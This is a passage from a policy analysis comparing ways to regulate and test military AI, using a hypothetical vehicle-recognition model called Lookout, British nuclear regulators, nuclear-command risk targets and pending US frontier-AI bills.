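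In its simplest form, this division of labour would miss Lookout's fault, which came from the tuning, because neither group would check what the tuning had changed. The civilians would correctly report that the base model can recognise a water tanker, and the army's testers would correctly report that Lookout works on the army's northern range.

A fairly easy remedy would be for the civilians to rerun their usual tests on the tuned version, using public photographs of vehicles in many countries. If the base model had identified 98% of tankers in dry places and Lookout identified 80%, the army would know before fielding Lookout that something had gone wrong. The testers would not have to see any drone footage, but they would need a new copy each time the contractor retuned Lookout, and they would learn nothing about how tired officers used it. They could publish their findings on the base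 model, but the results for Lookout would stay classified.

### A common standard with a classified annex

Computer security provides a precedent for military and civilian agencies sharing standards. Since 2009, NIST, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies have used one published catalogue of security measures for government computers. Agencies that run national security systems choose measures from the same catalogue as other agencies and add their own requirements, some of which are not public. In 2003, the NSA also approved a public encryption standard for protecting information up to top secret.

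For military AI, the public part could set out what to test. It might require testers to try a system in every kind of terrain where the army will use it, and to retest it after any tuning. The annex, which only people with clearances would read, would list the terrains, the enemy's known tricks and the passing scores.

This would have caught Lookout's fault before the army sent it to a dry region, provided that the testers followed the standard. But a standard doesn't come with inspectors, so the defence ministry would have to enforce it through orders and contracts. The public could read the rules without finding out whether any system had met them.

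Critics could reasonably worry that exceptions in the annex would undermine the standard. Officials might waive the terrain test, and nobody outside the ministry would know. The public text could prevent this by letting the annex set scores and add requirements but not remove any. Someone outside the ministry with a clearance, such as a legislator's staff member, would still have to read the annex to check that it followed this rule.

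### Numerical limits for nuclear command

The choice of pass mark matters most for the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry launch orders. The United States and China have both affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that this commitment is too weak, because a person in full control can still order a launch in response to a false warning. They propose borrowing a method from civilian nuclear regulation.

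Early rules for power reactors mostly listed the safety equipment that a plant must have. After its 1975 study of the odds of an accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gradually began to set targets for the outcome as well. By 1986 its benchmark was that a large release of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. With about a hundred reactors, that means less than one release in 10,000 years for the whole country. The NRC explains this kind of rule with a skydiver's parachute, which must open above 5,000 feet, whether a rip-cord or an automatic device opens it.

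For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in 10 million a year. Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, which starts from one fault and follows each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose that an AI warning system reports a missile that isn't there once a year. These figures are invented:

- Automatic cross-checks miss one in 1,000 of these false warnings.
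- Human operators miss one in 100 of those that get past the cross-checks.
- Leaders who receive a false warning order a launch one time in 100.

The annual risk is 1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10 million. This fault alone would use up the whole allowance. Now suppose the cross-checks run on the same base model as the warning system, so they tend to make the same mistakes and miss one false warning in ten. The risk rises to one in 100,000, a hundred times the allowance, even though a human still makes the decision.

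Nobody could confirm such a number by observation, because by the rule of three that would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch. Engineers would have to estimate it from tests of each part, and the Federation of American Scientists' memo counts more than 200 components in the American system. Saltini and Pan concede that the method deals poorly with human and organisational failures. An enemy could also choose an input that defeats several safeguards together, and multiplying their separate failure rates would then badly understate the risk.

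They answer that the attempt would be worthwhile even if it failed, because governments that could not calculate the risk, or could not get it low enough, would know that a promise of human control was not sufficient. This is a persuasive reason to draw the tree, but a less persuasive reason to trust the final figure. The method is probably best for comparing designs, since it would expose the shared base model in the example even if the other numbers were wrong. The NRC still requires several layers of backup partly because its own estimates have the same weaknesses.

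The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a less ambitious framework, which the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would themselves apply. They would test how often models make things up and try the models with operators who are tired or under pressure. The framework sets no numerical limit and gives no role to a civilian regulator.

Numbers are much easier to use for a system like Lookout. By the rule of three, making no mistakes on 3,000 varied pictures of civilian vehicles would be enough to support a limit of one error in 1,000.

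### Paired regulators in Britain

Britain has two nuclear safety regulators. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which is independent of the Ministry of Defence, licenses power stations and some defence sites, including Aldermaston and Burghfield, where Britain makes its warheads. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which is part of the ministry, covers what the licensing law leaves out, such as submarine reactors and naval bases that the ministry runs itself. The two inspect together where their work overlaps, for example at Devonport, where a company refits nuclear submarines next to a naval base.

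The civilian inspectors have security clearances. They don't judge warhead design, but they can enter the factory, order improvements, stop dangerous work and prosecute. In 2012 they served a legal notice on Aldermaston's operator after corrosion appeared in a building's steelwork. They also prosecuted the operator over an electrical accident, and in 2018 a court fined it £1 million.

This is good evidence against the fear in Congress in 1988 that full regulation of the weapons plants would amount to disarmament, since Britain still has its warheads. But Britain's arsenal is far smaller than America's, so a stoppage at one building may have been easier to absorb. Enforcement also did not fix the problems quickly, and the regulator kept Aldermaston under closer supervision than usual for years.

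The defence regulator is weaker because it belongs to the ministry whose work it checks. It can restrict activities, but the public learns little about this. The ministry used to publish the regulator's annual reports but later stopped, citing national security.

AI might have a similar pair of regulators, with a civilian regulator licensing the companies that make and tune models and a defence regulator authorising each military use. When the analysts reported the tankers, the defence regulator could tell the army to stop using Lookout for vehicles in dry country. The civilian regulator could inspect the contractor to find out whether it had tuned other customers' models in the same way.

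One objection is that each regulator could assume the other was handling a fault like Lookout's. Britain addresses this problem with joint inspections, which work partly because a nuclear site stays in one place and has one known operator. But copies of a model may be at the contractor's office, in a cloud data centre and on an army laptop. The regulators would need to agree in advance who was responsible for the tuned version.

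The United States would also need a civilian regulator before it could pair one with anything, since CAISI has no power to compel.

### Joint task forces

A task force doesn't require a new law. CAISI's Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) group began in November 2024 and seems to still be operating.

TRAINS lets people who already have security clearances share methods and test models together, but it does not inspect military units. Its members see only what their agencies decide to bring. It cannot issue orders and has no general duty to publish.

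If the army's representative mentioned the water tankers at a meeting, a model evaluator might recognise the signs of overly narrow tuning the same day, and a colleague from a national laboratory might have seen the same problem in a different system. But the analyst in the example thought the mistake was a one-off, so her unit may never have told the representative about it.

A group like TRAINS could easily end up talking and doing little else, and an administration could let it lapse without an announcement. Its defenders can point to the security catalogue of 2009, which came from a joint task force of civilian, military and intelligence officials and is still in use. That task force had a document to write, and TRAINS might have more effect if it had a similar job, such as writing common tests for models that both hospitals and armies use.

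### How the five compare

The entries below are estimates for Lookout, since there is no public record of anyone trying these arrangements on a targeting system in use.

| Arrangement | Speed of discovery | Secrecy | Delay to the mission | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | Weeks, if inspectors can read the logs | A small cleared staff sees sensitive records | None, unless the army decides to pause | Advice and replies, with secrets removed |
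| Civilian testers | Before fielding, if they test the tuned version; otherwise they probably miss it | Testers need the model but not the targets | Days for each new version | Results for the base model, if the testers publish |
| Common standard | Before fielding, if the army follows it | Sensitive details stay in the annex | Perhaps weeks of field tests | Rules but not results |
| Paired regulators | Days after a unit reports the fault | Two cleared staffs, so more possible leaks | Potentially the longest, because a regulator can suspend use | Prosecutions and some notices on the civilian side, little on the defence side |
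| Joint task force | Whenever a member happens to raise it | Members already have clearances | None | Almost none |

Even the longest delay may be tolerable. If a regulator suspended one function in one region, Lookout would still work elsewhere, and analysts in the affected region could identify vehicles by eye, as they did before. They would be slower, which could endanger troops waiting for a strike on a real fuel convoy. An emergency override for the defence minister, like the written exceptions in NSPM-11, would limit this danger.

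Testing before fielding and monitoring afterwards also find different faults. A common standard and civilian testers could have dealt with the water tanker problem easily, because it was there from the start. They would be little help if the enemy repainted its trucks in the second month. Only someone with continuing access to the logs would be likely to notice that, and among outsiders, only the board or the regulators would have that access.

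### The bills in Congress

Three bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft at the beginning of December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Such a regulator could become the civilian half of a British-style pair. But the bills mainly concern developers and would affect military use mostly through the base model.

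The *FRONTIER Act* has the clearest wording on government use. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses much the same thresholds for a catastrophic risk as California's law and, like that law, excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three.

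The July exclusion is narrower than a military exemption. Developers' "critical safety incidents" include the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control over a model, and neither definition depends on catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore have to report losing control of a model it supplied to the Pentagon. The reports would go to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

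The case of Lookout's tankers would almost certainly not count as a catastrophic risk, even if many people died. To qualify, the model would have to help someone make or release certain weapons, escape control, or, with "no meaningful human oversight", carry out a cyberattack or an act like murder. Lookout only suggests targets to an officer, though a lawyer might argue that an officer who approves a target every few seconds provides no meaningful oversight. If that argument succeeded, the federal exclusion would depend on whether the strike was lawful, which outsiders may be unable to establish.

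*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the July bill would also let the commerce secretary order developers to suspend or restrict a model, including one they use only internally. Because such an order would be addressed to the developer, it might stop the company from supplying updates to the army, but it would not obviously require the army to switch off a copy it already had.

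Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. That requirement would cover Lookout's base model if the company sold it to the public, and a refusal could keep the model from both civilian and military customers. A version delivered only to a classified network might not count as a release. Schiff had addressed military AI in a separate bill in June, the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act. UPI reported that this bill would limit the Pentagon's use of AI in lethal strikes and set up oversight of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and of AI surveillance systems.

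The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to giving civilian testers a chance to find a fault like Lookout's. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external deployment. If the evaluators had clearances, and if "external" included delivery to the Pentagon, they could compare the base model with the military version before the army received it. They would still miss Lookout if a small contractor tuned the model at its own office.

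The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions national security only as something that unchecked AI threatens, and does not discuss military use. The draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A family harmed by Lookout would then have a new legal claim, but the protections courts give to combat and military contractors might still defeat it. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and by then the army would probably be using a different model.
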